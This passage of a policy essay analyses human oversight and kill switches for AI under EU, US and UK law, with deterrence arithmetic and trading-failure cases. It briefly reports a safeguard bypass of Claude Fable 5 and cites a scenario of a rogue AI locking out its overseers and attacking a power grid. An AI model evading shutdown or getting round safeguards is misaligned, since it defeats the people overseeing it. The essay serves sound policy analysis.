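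Few of these records exist yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on logs, technical files and deployers along with Article 14. Article 73, which is in a different chapter, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so providers probably have little to report until 2 December 2027. The amendments also provide for the Commission to limit the logging and oversight requirements for some AI in regulated products, where other safety laws give equivalent protection.

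### When a penalty changes what a company does

A company that cares only about money complies with a duty when the expected penalty for ignoring it is higher than the cost of compliance:

p × F > C

Here p is the yearly probability that the authorities catch and penalise a company in breach, F is the penalty, and C is the yearly cost of complying. If proper oversight costs €200,000 a year and the penalty is €3 million, the company complies when p is above C/F = 200,000 / 3,000,000, or about 6.7 per cent. The authorities would have to catch and penalise it slightly more than once every fifteen years on average.

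Logs can raise p, which is the chance of an investigation multiplied by the chance that investigators can prove a breach. Suppose the authority investigates the company in 15 per cent of years. If it can prove a breach in 30 per cent of investigations, p is 4.5 per cent and the expected penalty is €135,000, so the company saves money by ignoring the duty. If logs raise the chance of proof to 60 per cent, p is 9 per cent and the expected penalty is €270,000. Compliance is then cheaper, even if logging adds €40,000 a year to its cost.

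A company that plans to neglect oversight might also neglect its logs. To prevent this, the penalty for missing logs has to be at least as severe as the penalty for what they would have shown. The Act partly addresses this, since failing to keep logs is itself a breach, and an inspector can easily prove it by asking for them.

Article 99 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fines for providers and deployers that breach their main duties for high-risk systems. These fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for misleading an authority can reach €7.5 million or 1 per cent. Authorities must consider the gravity of the breach and whether the company was negligent, so €3 million is a more realistic figure for the example than €15 million.

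For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the *lower* of the two amounts. A provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000. If proper oversight still costs it €200,000 a year, the authorities would need a 33 per cent chance of catching it for the fine to deter it, which most regulators could not plausibly achieve. Oversight may be cheaper for a small company, but a two-person start-up can sell an agent that does as much damage as a large company's. Fines deter small companies least, and relying on fines alone would be a mistake.

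The size of p also depends on staff and powers. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same corporate group. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines, including periodic penalties. The amendments call on the Commission to give the office enough people and money. If the Commission doesn't, the high maximum fines will have little effect.

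### What the new product liability rules add

People injured by an AI system may be able to use the same records to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until the country has written it into law. The directive became more important in February 2025, when, as Bauer notes, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made claims easier to prove.

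The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, whether or not it was negligent. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
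- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

The provider can rebut each presumption, but if its stop button does not work, it could be fined under the AI Act and then start at a disadvantage in court, because Article 14 is meant to protect health and safety. The presumption about undisclosed evidence also makes it riskier to hide a damaging log.

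This liability adds to the deterrent effect of fines. If neglecting oversight adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of paying €4 million in damages, the expected cost is €40,000 a year. In the earlier example, expected fines then have to cover only the remaining €160,000, so the detection probability needed for deterrence falls from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent.

Injured people generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but a company may be free to delete its logs after six months. The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company still has, so someone who takes a year to find a lawyer may find that the company has lawfully deleted the best evidence. Six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose. Regulators could therefore insist on a longer period, and they should do so for systems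 that can injure people.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. A job applicant who suffers discrimination cannot use it, and neither can a company that loses money because of a trading agent. A business customer in that position mostly has to rely on its contract.

### Bauer's model of contractual penalties

A provider could promise to pay its customer a large sum if the work fails, and the customer might learn more from that promise than from a training certificate. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large a promised payment courts will enforce. The "penalty" in the model is this contractual payment, not a fine under the AI Act.

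A customer cannot see whether the provider still has people who can catch the AI's mistakes, because the finished work looks the same either way. People's ability to catch mistakes also tends to fade when the AI is good. A customer or regulator can check that the provider assigned and trained someone, but Bauer calls these procedures "a poor proxy" for the ability itself. In one study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

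Let v be the value of the work and θ the probability that the customer can prove a failure. For the promised payment L to cover the customer's loss on average, it must satisfy:

L ≥ v / θ

If the work is worth €100,000, the amount promised has to be at least €125,000 when the customer can prove 80 per cent of failures, and at least €200,000 when the customer can prove only half. Good logs raise the share of failures the customer can prove and so reduce the amount needed. In the model, that share falls when the checking AI has the same base model as the AI that produced the work, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

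The promise is worthless if the provider cannot pay the promised sum or a court will not enforce it. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts refuse to enforce such a sum only if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that courts would accept real oversight ability as such an interest, but only where these promises could distinguish providers that have the ability from those that don't. This is circular, because customers can learn something from a large promise only if they expect courts to enforce it, and courts would enforce it only if customers could learn something from such promises.

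Bauer expresses this as:

D(m) = 1 + λF(m)

Here m is the multiple of actual loss that people expect courts to enforce, and D(m) is the multiple they expect after courts respond. F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be informative, and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. When m is 1, F is zero because customers can never prove every failure. D is then 1, so courts that award only compensation keep doing so, and no promise certifies anything.

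If λ is large enough, a second stable outcome appears. Under Bauer's figures for England, courts would enforce penalties of up to four times the loss, and the tipping point is a multiple of 1.77. Expectations above that point rise to four, and expectations below it fall back to one. So in this model, oversight suffers when the enforceable penalty is too small, because people cannot tell from a promise capped at actual loss that anyone capable is watching.

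Insurance sets a limit on what providers can pay. In the model, if insurers withdraw and providers can cover only 1.5 times the loss, expectations fall below the tipping point within three periods and stay there after the insurers return. A one-period withdrawal does no lasting damage. Bauer applies this to the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, and argues that a modest backstop provided in time would be worth more than generous cover later.

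The tipping point is a weak basis for policy. Bauer knows of no judgment that accepts oversight ability as a legitimate interest, and a ruling against it would leave only compensation in the country where the court ruled. The multiple of four comes from one line of English litigation over a default interest rate. Companies might also avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which courts do not review as a penalty. Bauer checked the core of the argument in the proof assistant Lean, so that part follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions themselves are in doubt. The requirement that L be at least v/θ depends on far fewer assumptions, and it gives providers a commercial reason to keep good logs even if no regulator asks for them.

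### Planning for overseers who fail

Overseers may be poorly trained, bored or under pressure from an employer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes planning for this as democracies plan for bad officials. Democracies hold elections, divide powers and allow appeals because nobody can be sure that officials will be competent and honest. These safeguards can help people trust the institutions more. Writing about drafts of the AI Act, Laux derives six principles, mainly for public institutions, that cover overseers, auditors and the bodies that review their work.

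| Principle | What it means for oversight | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show by testing that overseers can do the job | People may disagree about what a good result is, especially on fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate outside auditors so that they do not depend on one client | New auditors may have less skill and experience |
| Collective decisions | Involve several people, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less | Groups can amplify errors, and two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy |
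| Limited competence of institutions | Have several capable bodies check one another | Power may move to a less expert body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let affected people complain, appeal or sue | They need to know how and why oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how overseers perform in tests | Ordinary people must be able to understand the information |

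Laux expects all six principles to help counter bad incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. Of these, justification is the most useful for stop mandates, because a company that has to test its overseers will find out whether they can stop the system. Laux thinks the draft Act did not require such tests, but wants technical standards to make companies disclose how overseers perform. The unfinished European standard on human oversight would be an obvious place for that requirement.

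Requiring two people to agree before stopping a fast agent would cause delay when time matters most. It would be better to let any one overseer stop the system and require two people to restart it.

### Paperwork, blame and irreversible harm

Critics can reply that companies will produce the records and change nothing else. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes this problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated data-matching to demand money from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, and a log of their approvals would have looked like evidence of oversight, but many processed the notices without a proper review because management set volume targets.

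Suppose a token overseer and a set of certificates cost €30,000 a year and real oversight costs €200,000, so a company saves €170,000 by pretending. With a €3 million penalty, the deterrence formula requires a yearly chance of detection above 5.7 per cent, and an inspector who checks only the certificates has almost no chance of detecting the pretence. Regulators can improve the odds by requiring automatic timestamps for alerts and interventions. They can also hold unannounced drills, which are much harder to fake than training records, in which someone introduces a fault and measures what the overseer does.

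The penalty may also fall on the wrong person. The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive mostly avoid this by penalising companies, but a log that names the overseer makes it easier for her employer to blame her. The EDPS also describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into categories and let advisers override the result. The advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A log that showed only the advisers' decisions would have made them look careless.

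The log should therefore also record what was on the overseer's screen, how much time she had and how many cases or systems she was watching. Companies should keep the instructions managers gave her too. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving overseers responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and offer a template for documenting who oversees what and with which resources. An employer that wants to blame an overseer should first have to show from such records that she had a real chance to intervene. Laux suggests considering liability for overseers who fail through intent or negligence. With fast systems, it would be safer to limit liability to intentional failures, because missing a two-second warning is too easily called negligence.

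The most serious objection is that a payment does not reverse a death or restore the only copy of a medical archive. Fear of the penalty may lead a company to prevent such harm, but a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a provider worth €5 million neglects oversight and so runs a 2 per cent yearly risk of causing €100 million of damage. The expected harm is €2 million a year, but the provider's own expected loss is only €100,000, so it will not spend €200,000 on oversight to avoid that loss. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer inspected the system and charged more for poor oversight. Where an action is both catastrophic and irreversible, the law should require a person's approval beforehand or keep the system from taking the action at all.

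## The case for the stop as a last-resort brake

A stop that comes too late to prevent all the harm can still prevent some of it. People who value the stop button as a last resort think this *damage limitation* is reason enough to require one. A train driver who sees a blocked line too late to avoid a crash still brakes, because a slower crash does less damage. Perez traces the idea in American law to 1893, when Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains to give drivers control over their speed.

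Oversight duties can deter companies from cutting corners even if nobody ever presses the stop button. The button can limit damage only if someone presses it, but even a slow press helps if it comes before the harm would have ended anyway.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible but missing, AI agents mostly lacked the technical means for one, and a law can require providers to build those means. The 80 per cent figure may overstate the problem, since a system that someone stops early might never make the news.

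### How much a late stop saves

Stop latency, T, has four parts:

T = detection + decision + execution + clearing

Clearing is the time until the work that the system has already issued either finishes or gets cancelled. If the system does harm at a steady rate and would otherwise go on for a period H, the share of the harm that a stop averts is:

1 − T/H, or zero if T is greater than H

Suppose a shop's AI agent starts issuing 20 wrong refunds of €50 every minute. That costs €1,000 a minute, or €480,000 over an eight-hour day. An employee notices after six minutes and takes four more to decide to stop the agent. Halting it takes 30 seconds, and payments already in the queue go out for another 90 seconds. T is then 12 minutes, and the shop loses €12,000. The stop saves the other €468,000, or 97.5 per cent of the day's potential loss, even though 240 wrong refunds went out while the employee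 was supposedly in control, which the critics would count as a failure.

In this example, each minute cut from any part of T saves €1,000. A button that worked instantly would save another €500, while an alert after one minute instead of six would save €5,000. A law that concentrates on the button therefore targets the part of T where the possible savings are smallest. Real overseers may also need much longer than six minutes to notice a problem. OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and if T is four days, a stop prevents none of a loss that builds up over eight hours.

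The formula overstates the benefit of the stop mandate itself. Even without a stop button, the shop would have stopped the agent before the end of the day once someone had noticed the refunds. If the IT department would have needed an hour to shut down the server, instead of the 30 seconds the button took, the total loss would have been €71,500, so the button saved €59,500. A mandate helps most where the other way to stop a system is slow or nobody has thought of one.

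### Harm that spreads and harm that is already done

Some harm grows. Imagine malicious software that starts on one computer and doubles the number of infected machines every ten minutes. After two hours it has infected 4,096. If someone stops it everywhere after one hour, it has infected only 64, so the stop averts more than 98 per cent of the infections even though half the time has gone. With a doubling time d, the share averted is roughly:

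1 − 2^(−(H − T)/d)

A late stop looks better when harm keeps doubling than when it is steady, where stopping halfway averts only half. But every further ten minutes of delay doubles the damage and makes the stop harder to carry out. After an hour, somebody has to halt 64 machines, which may belong to different companies, and missing one is enough to start the spread again.

| How the harm develops | Example | Value of a late stop |
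|---|---|---|
| Steadily, in separate units | Wrong refunds | Prevents everything after the stop |
| By spreading | Software that copies itself | High at first, then falls quickly |
| After a build-up | An agent collecting passwords for an attack | Complete, if the stop comes before the attack |
| All at once | Deleting the only copy of an archive | None |
| When the system goes off | Software balancing a power grid | Negative, unless something else takes over |

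If an agent deletes an archive in its first second, no human overseer will prevent any of the loss, and a company should not be able to list its stop button as a safeguard against it. But irreversible harm can also happen gradually. If an agent permanently deletes ten thousand folders one after another, someone who stops it halfway saves five thousand.

### Trading firms and their kill functions

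Share trading has used fast automated systems for much longer than most industries, and its best-documented failure supports the case for a brake. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its order-routing software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. According to the 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth still contained an old function that the new code accidentally reactivated. While handling 212 customer orders, the software sent millions of orders to the market and made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

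Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Had the losses been steady, a stop after five minutes would have averted almost nine tenths of the total. This is only a rough estimate, because Knight also had to sell the shares it had accumulated at whatever price it could get.

Knight's staff had warning of the error and time to respond. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, the engineers tried to repair the software while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too. According to the SEC, Knight had no proper procedure for such an incident. Someone with the authority to disconnect the whole system without first understanding the fault would have done much better.

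Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this a "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

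This is more precise than Article 14 of the AI Act because it names the work that must stop. But cancelling unexecuted orders would only have slowed the growth of Knight's losses. Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of shares it never meant to buy.

In a later case, a person used a late stop successfully. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024. The algorithm sold less than one per cent of what it received, although the sales coincided with a short, sharp fall in some European share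 indices.

Trading is unusually well suited to a stop button. A firm can list its outstanding orders and cancel them, and it has a strong incentive to stop because much of the money at risk is its own. An AI agent that works through email, databases and other companies' websites may leave no such list, and the people it harms may have no connection to the company running it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

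Governments can also try to stop a model at its provider, as the United States did in June 2026. The AI company Anthropic had released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

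Accounts of that day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the latest model. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

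The withdrawal therefore took more than four and a half hours from the written order and about nine from the reported phone call. Stopping the refund agent after the first delay would avert about 42 per cent of the loss, and stopping it after the second would avert none. A government order to a provider is too slow for an emergency that lasts minutes, but it might suit a danger that lasts weeks, such as criminals learning how to misuse a newly released model.

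Whether there was such a danger is still disputed. According to Rozenshtein, the government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, says the supposed bypass consisted of asking the model to "fix this code". He calls the episode stupid but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

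The stop lasted nineteen days. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter to block the demonstrated bypass. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable's worldwide return on 1 July. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt the cyber-defenders who had been using the models in the meantime. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown certainly did not achieve safety.

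That last judgment is too confident. The government published no estimate of the harm it expected, so nobody outside it can calculate how much harm the stop prevented. But the episode shows that a provider can withdraw a model worldwide within hours, at least when the model runs only on servers the provider controls. It could not have withdrawn a model that users had already downloaded.

### American proposals for a kill switch

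The US government based the order on export-control law because it had no law written for stopping AI. Rozenshtein thinks this gave the order a plausible legal framework, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export". Congress has still not passed one, and the three best-known American proposals would mostly make companies build the means to stop their AI systems.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came first. Before training one of the largest and most expensive models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant ending the training and operation of the model and of any modified versions under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. The bill did not require developers to stop copies outside their control, which would often be impossible.

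Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His warning resembles Green's complaint about human oversight, but it concerned which models the law covered, and he said little about whether anyone could stop them in time.

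Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom issued his own order calling for faster independent audits of AI and the development of a verified kill switch for the most advanced systems. He cited incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. The order begins work on a switch, but companies do not yet have a finished standard to meet. The Santa Monica Daily Press opinion article *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) welcomes the order but urges California to also address the authority that people delegate to AI agents. This is a sensible addition, because if the refund agent needed approval to pay out more than €500 an hour, it could lose at most €4,000 in a day even if nobody pressed stop.

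The federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026. Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that it would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, and in November researchers were still describing kill-switch laws as proposals. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

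The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and attributes it to science-fiction scenarios. In one, a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out the people trying to stop it, and then attacks the power grid. This scenario is more relevant to how to design a switch than to whether to have one. A switch that relies on passwords the system can change is poorly designed, and a provider could put the means of cutting power or network access out of the system's reach.

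### Why the British government refused

British politicians have proposed a broader power that would let a minister order a shutdown directly. Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it compromises critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

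The UK government rejected a call for a kill switch on 11 September 2026. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's main reason was that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces that explanation from the BBC, along with a comment from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that switching off access in an emergency would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

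Both points are right about a model that runs abroad. Cutting off British users would not stop an attacker in another country from using a foreign data centre to attack a British hospital. But NC12 was also meant for systems running in data centres that a British minister can reach, and shutting those down could end the harm. The government would have a stronger objection if it could show that few serious incidents would involve systems running on British servers, or that shutting down a data centre would usually do more harm than the incident.

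Dependence on foreign providers also means that other governments could disrupt services in Britain. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah cited the American decision on Fable 5 as an example of how a foreign government could derail Britain's plans for digital public services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" and that Britain should buy more technology from British firms. Civo would benefit from that advice, but the June withdrawal supports his point that someone outside Britain can already shut off services used there.

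The government's position has since moved a little. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also promised to pass the cyber security bill, but the announcement did not mention a shutdown power. An agreement among the countries where the largest models run would answer the Cabinet Office's objection, but it would probably take years.

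### Narrow stops, broad stops and who decides

"Kill switch" can mean anything from blocking one account to cutting the power to a data centre. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe several levels at which someone can intervene, from chips and buildings to software and communications networks. At each level, whoever has technical control can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block a single address or disconnect many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. The person with this control often works for neither the model's developer nor its user.

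The right stop depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to cut off his access. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, which the companies involved would have to coordinate. Before giving an order, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive effective intervention is, who controls it and how to reach them. She also needs a way to verify that it worked. Working out any of this during the incident adds to T.

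Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, while a global one would be almost impossible. He thinks local stops could be enough for the incidents so far, but warns that companies have commercial reasons not to use them.

Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests building the stop into data-centre chips, which would run only if they received a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could stop a chip within about a minute by withholding the message. But a fault in the messaging service could also shut down every properly working system that relied on it, including hospital software. The design would need several independent senders and a very good reason to cover more than a few of the most dangerous systems.

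The breadth of a stop also affects how much evidence should be necessary. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × R > K

where p is the probability that the system really is doing harm, R is the harm that a stop would still avert, and K is the cost of stopping. With €468,000 of wrong refunds still to come and a cost of €5,000 in delayed service, the shop should halt its agent if the chance of a real fault is above about 1.1 per cent. Shutting down a data centre at a cost of €2 million would never be worthwhile for the same fault. An overseer can therefore reasonably stop one agent on a suspicion, but a minister should need much more before stopping thousands of customers' systems.

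None of this settles who should have the authority. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, criticizes lawmakers for wanting kill switches while leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what and when. The June withdrawal supports this criticism. Rozenshtein describes the order as "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. An official who can stop a model without meeting any published standard can also use that power to punish a company she dislikes.

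This objection is strong against an open-ended government power but much weaker against a stop button controlled by the company running the system. That company can already turn off its own software, and a mandate mainly ensures that it can do so quickly.

Government powers should come with a written standard and a way to review decisions. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessments find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. NC12 resolves more of the questions Frazier raised than the order did. It names the Secretary of State as the decision-maker, requires a report to Parliament within seven days and lets the High Court cancel enforcement measures or award compensation. However, its explicit route to the High Court does not clearly cover the original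 shutdown order, which is the decision a company would most want to challenge.

### Waiting for deaths or large losses

When harm builds up steadily, an emergency stop can prevent much of it even if nobody may use the stop until people have died or losses have passed some large sum. Critics who say such powers come too late are therefore only partly right about steady harm. Suppose nobody may stop the refund agent until it has lost €100,000. It reaches that figure after 100 minutes, and deciding, halting and clearing the queue take another six. The shop loses €106,000, but the stop averts 78 per cent of the day's loss.

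The critics are right about harm that happens all at once. If an AI system causes an explosion, a power to stop it that takes effect only after someone has died may come too late to save anyone. Waiting for a set amount of harm is also a bad rule when harm spreads, because by the time the total is large enough to qualify, there may be too many places to stop it. Vietnam's law has this problem, since its main duties to suspend a system begin only after a serious incident.

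Lawmakers can avoid it by basing the trigger on risk. Under NC12, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure in a relevant network, and that the failure had a "reasonable likelihood" of causing catastrophic harm. The minister could therefore act after such a failure but before anyone had died.

An earlier trigger allows action before harm occurs but causes more false alarms. In June 2026 the government acted before anyone had shown actual harm, and it then could not persuade many outsiders that the danger was real. The inequality above suggests requiring different levels of evidence for different stops. The overseer of a single agent should be free to stop it on slight evidence, because a mistaken stop does little harm and she can restart the agent the same afternoon. A minister who wants to shut down a data centre should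 have to show that the danger is serious and likely, and should have to lift the order if the evidence does not hold up.

Even a well-drafted trigger is of little use if the order takes nine hours to carry out. NC12 would therefore have required data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Those exercises would be useful even without the ministerial power, because a data centre that has practised shutting down can also do it when its own staff see the danger first.

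## The case for measured performance instead of a prescribed stop procedure

A company can install a stop button, train someone to press it and document both without ever finding out how long a stop takes. Advocates of measured performance want the law to require the company to demonstrate a result, for instance that its own staff can halt an agent within fifteen minutes of a fault, and to let it choose how to achieve that.

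The difference matters in cases like that of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit and killed in Arizona in 2018. The car had a human driver who could take over and brake. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) reports that the car's AI detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, while the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car would have satisfied a rule that required only a driver and a working brake, but it would probably have failed a test of how often a driver brakes in time after twenty uneventful minutes.

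### Devices, plans and results

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three kinds of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*. A technology-based rule prescribes a device or design. A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a company to make its own plan for identifying and controlling risks.

For the shop's refund agent, a technology-based rule might require a red button on the overseer's screen. A performance-based rule might limit the agent's losses to €6,000 before someone halts it. A management-based rule would require the shop to list the ways the agent could go wrong, write a procedure for each and keep the list up to date. An inspector can check the button by looking at it and the list and procedures by reading them, but she needs a drill or a reliable log to check the €6,000 limit.

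Performance-based rules can be loose or tight. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and researchers, gives the example of plants beside a railway. A loose rule would require that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight rule would require them to stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule is closer to what people care about, but it leaves the railway and the inspector more to argue over.

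Article 14 of the AI Act sets a very loose performance standard, that people can "effectively" oversee a system. It also specifies a device for doing so, a stop button or similar procedure. Other articles impose management-based duties, such as Article 26, which requires deployers to assign trained people to oversight. Coglianese and Crum see the Act's rules for high-risk systems as largely management-based because Article 9 requires continuous risk management throughout a system's life.

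The dispute is therefore partly about how authorities will test for effectiveness, and they could test strictly without any change to the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, that she knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and that there is a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers watch overseers at work and record whether they notice errors and intervene correctly. A checklist takes few resources, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. The European standard on human oversight is unfinished and could end up closer to a checklist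 or to an empirical test.

Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests can work for AI in general, because it has too many uses and changes too quickly. They prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a leash that someone must keep holding. But they accept that performance tests can be used for narrow applications, and that AI-assisted car brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes.

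A stop function, like a car's brakes, is easier to test than an AI system's overall performance. A regulator would struggle to define good work for an agent that drafts contracts one day and books travel the next, but she could time how long it takes to halt in much the same way for both tasks. The tolerable delay varies, so someone has to set it separately for each use.

### Proof before use

Green concludes that people mostly cannot correct algorithms as policymakers expect, and would therefore presume any proposed oversight ineffective until the government agency that wants to rely on it proves that it works.

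The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and Green notes that many academics and campaigners include facial recognition and predictive policing among them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair.

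If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test the two together. Developers would begin with laypeople in online experiments, which are quick and cheap, and then study the judges or social workers who would use the tool. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these studies suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would then have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, because this changes over time.

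Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for democratic approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them in the final decision.

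This would weaken the legitimation effect, since the council would see evidence about the overseer instead of only being told that one exists. It would be harder to apply to a private company, which has no council to answer to, though a regulator could review the evidence instead. Green also points out that better oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose. For example, a police force might pass every test of its ability to halt a surveillance system, even though it should never have bought the system.

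*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) made a similar proposal for the AI Act while it was still a draft. It called for mandatory tests of human oversight as part of the assessment that a high-risk system undergoes before sale. In the simplest version, testers would compare the results under human oversight with the results the system would have produced alone. This comparison counts both mistakes an overseer can make, leaving a wrong output in place and "correcting" a right one. The article in The Parliament Magazine goes further, calling for randomised controlled trials. Article 14 as adopted doesn't require such tests or trials.

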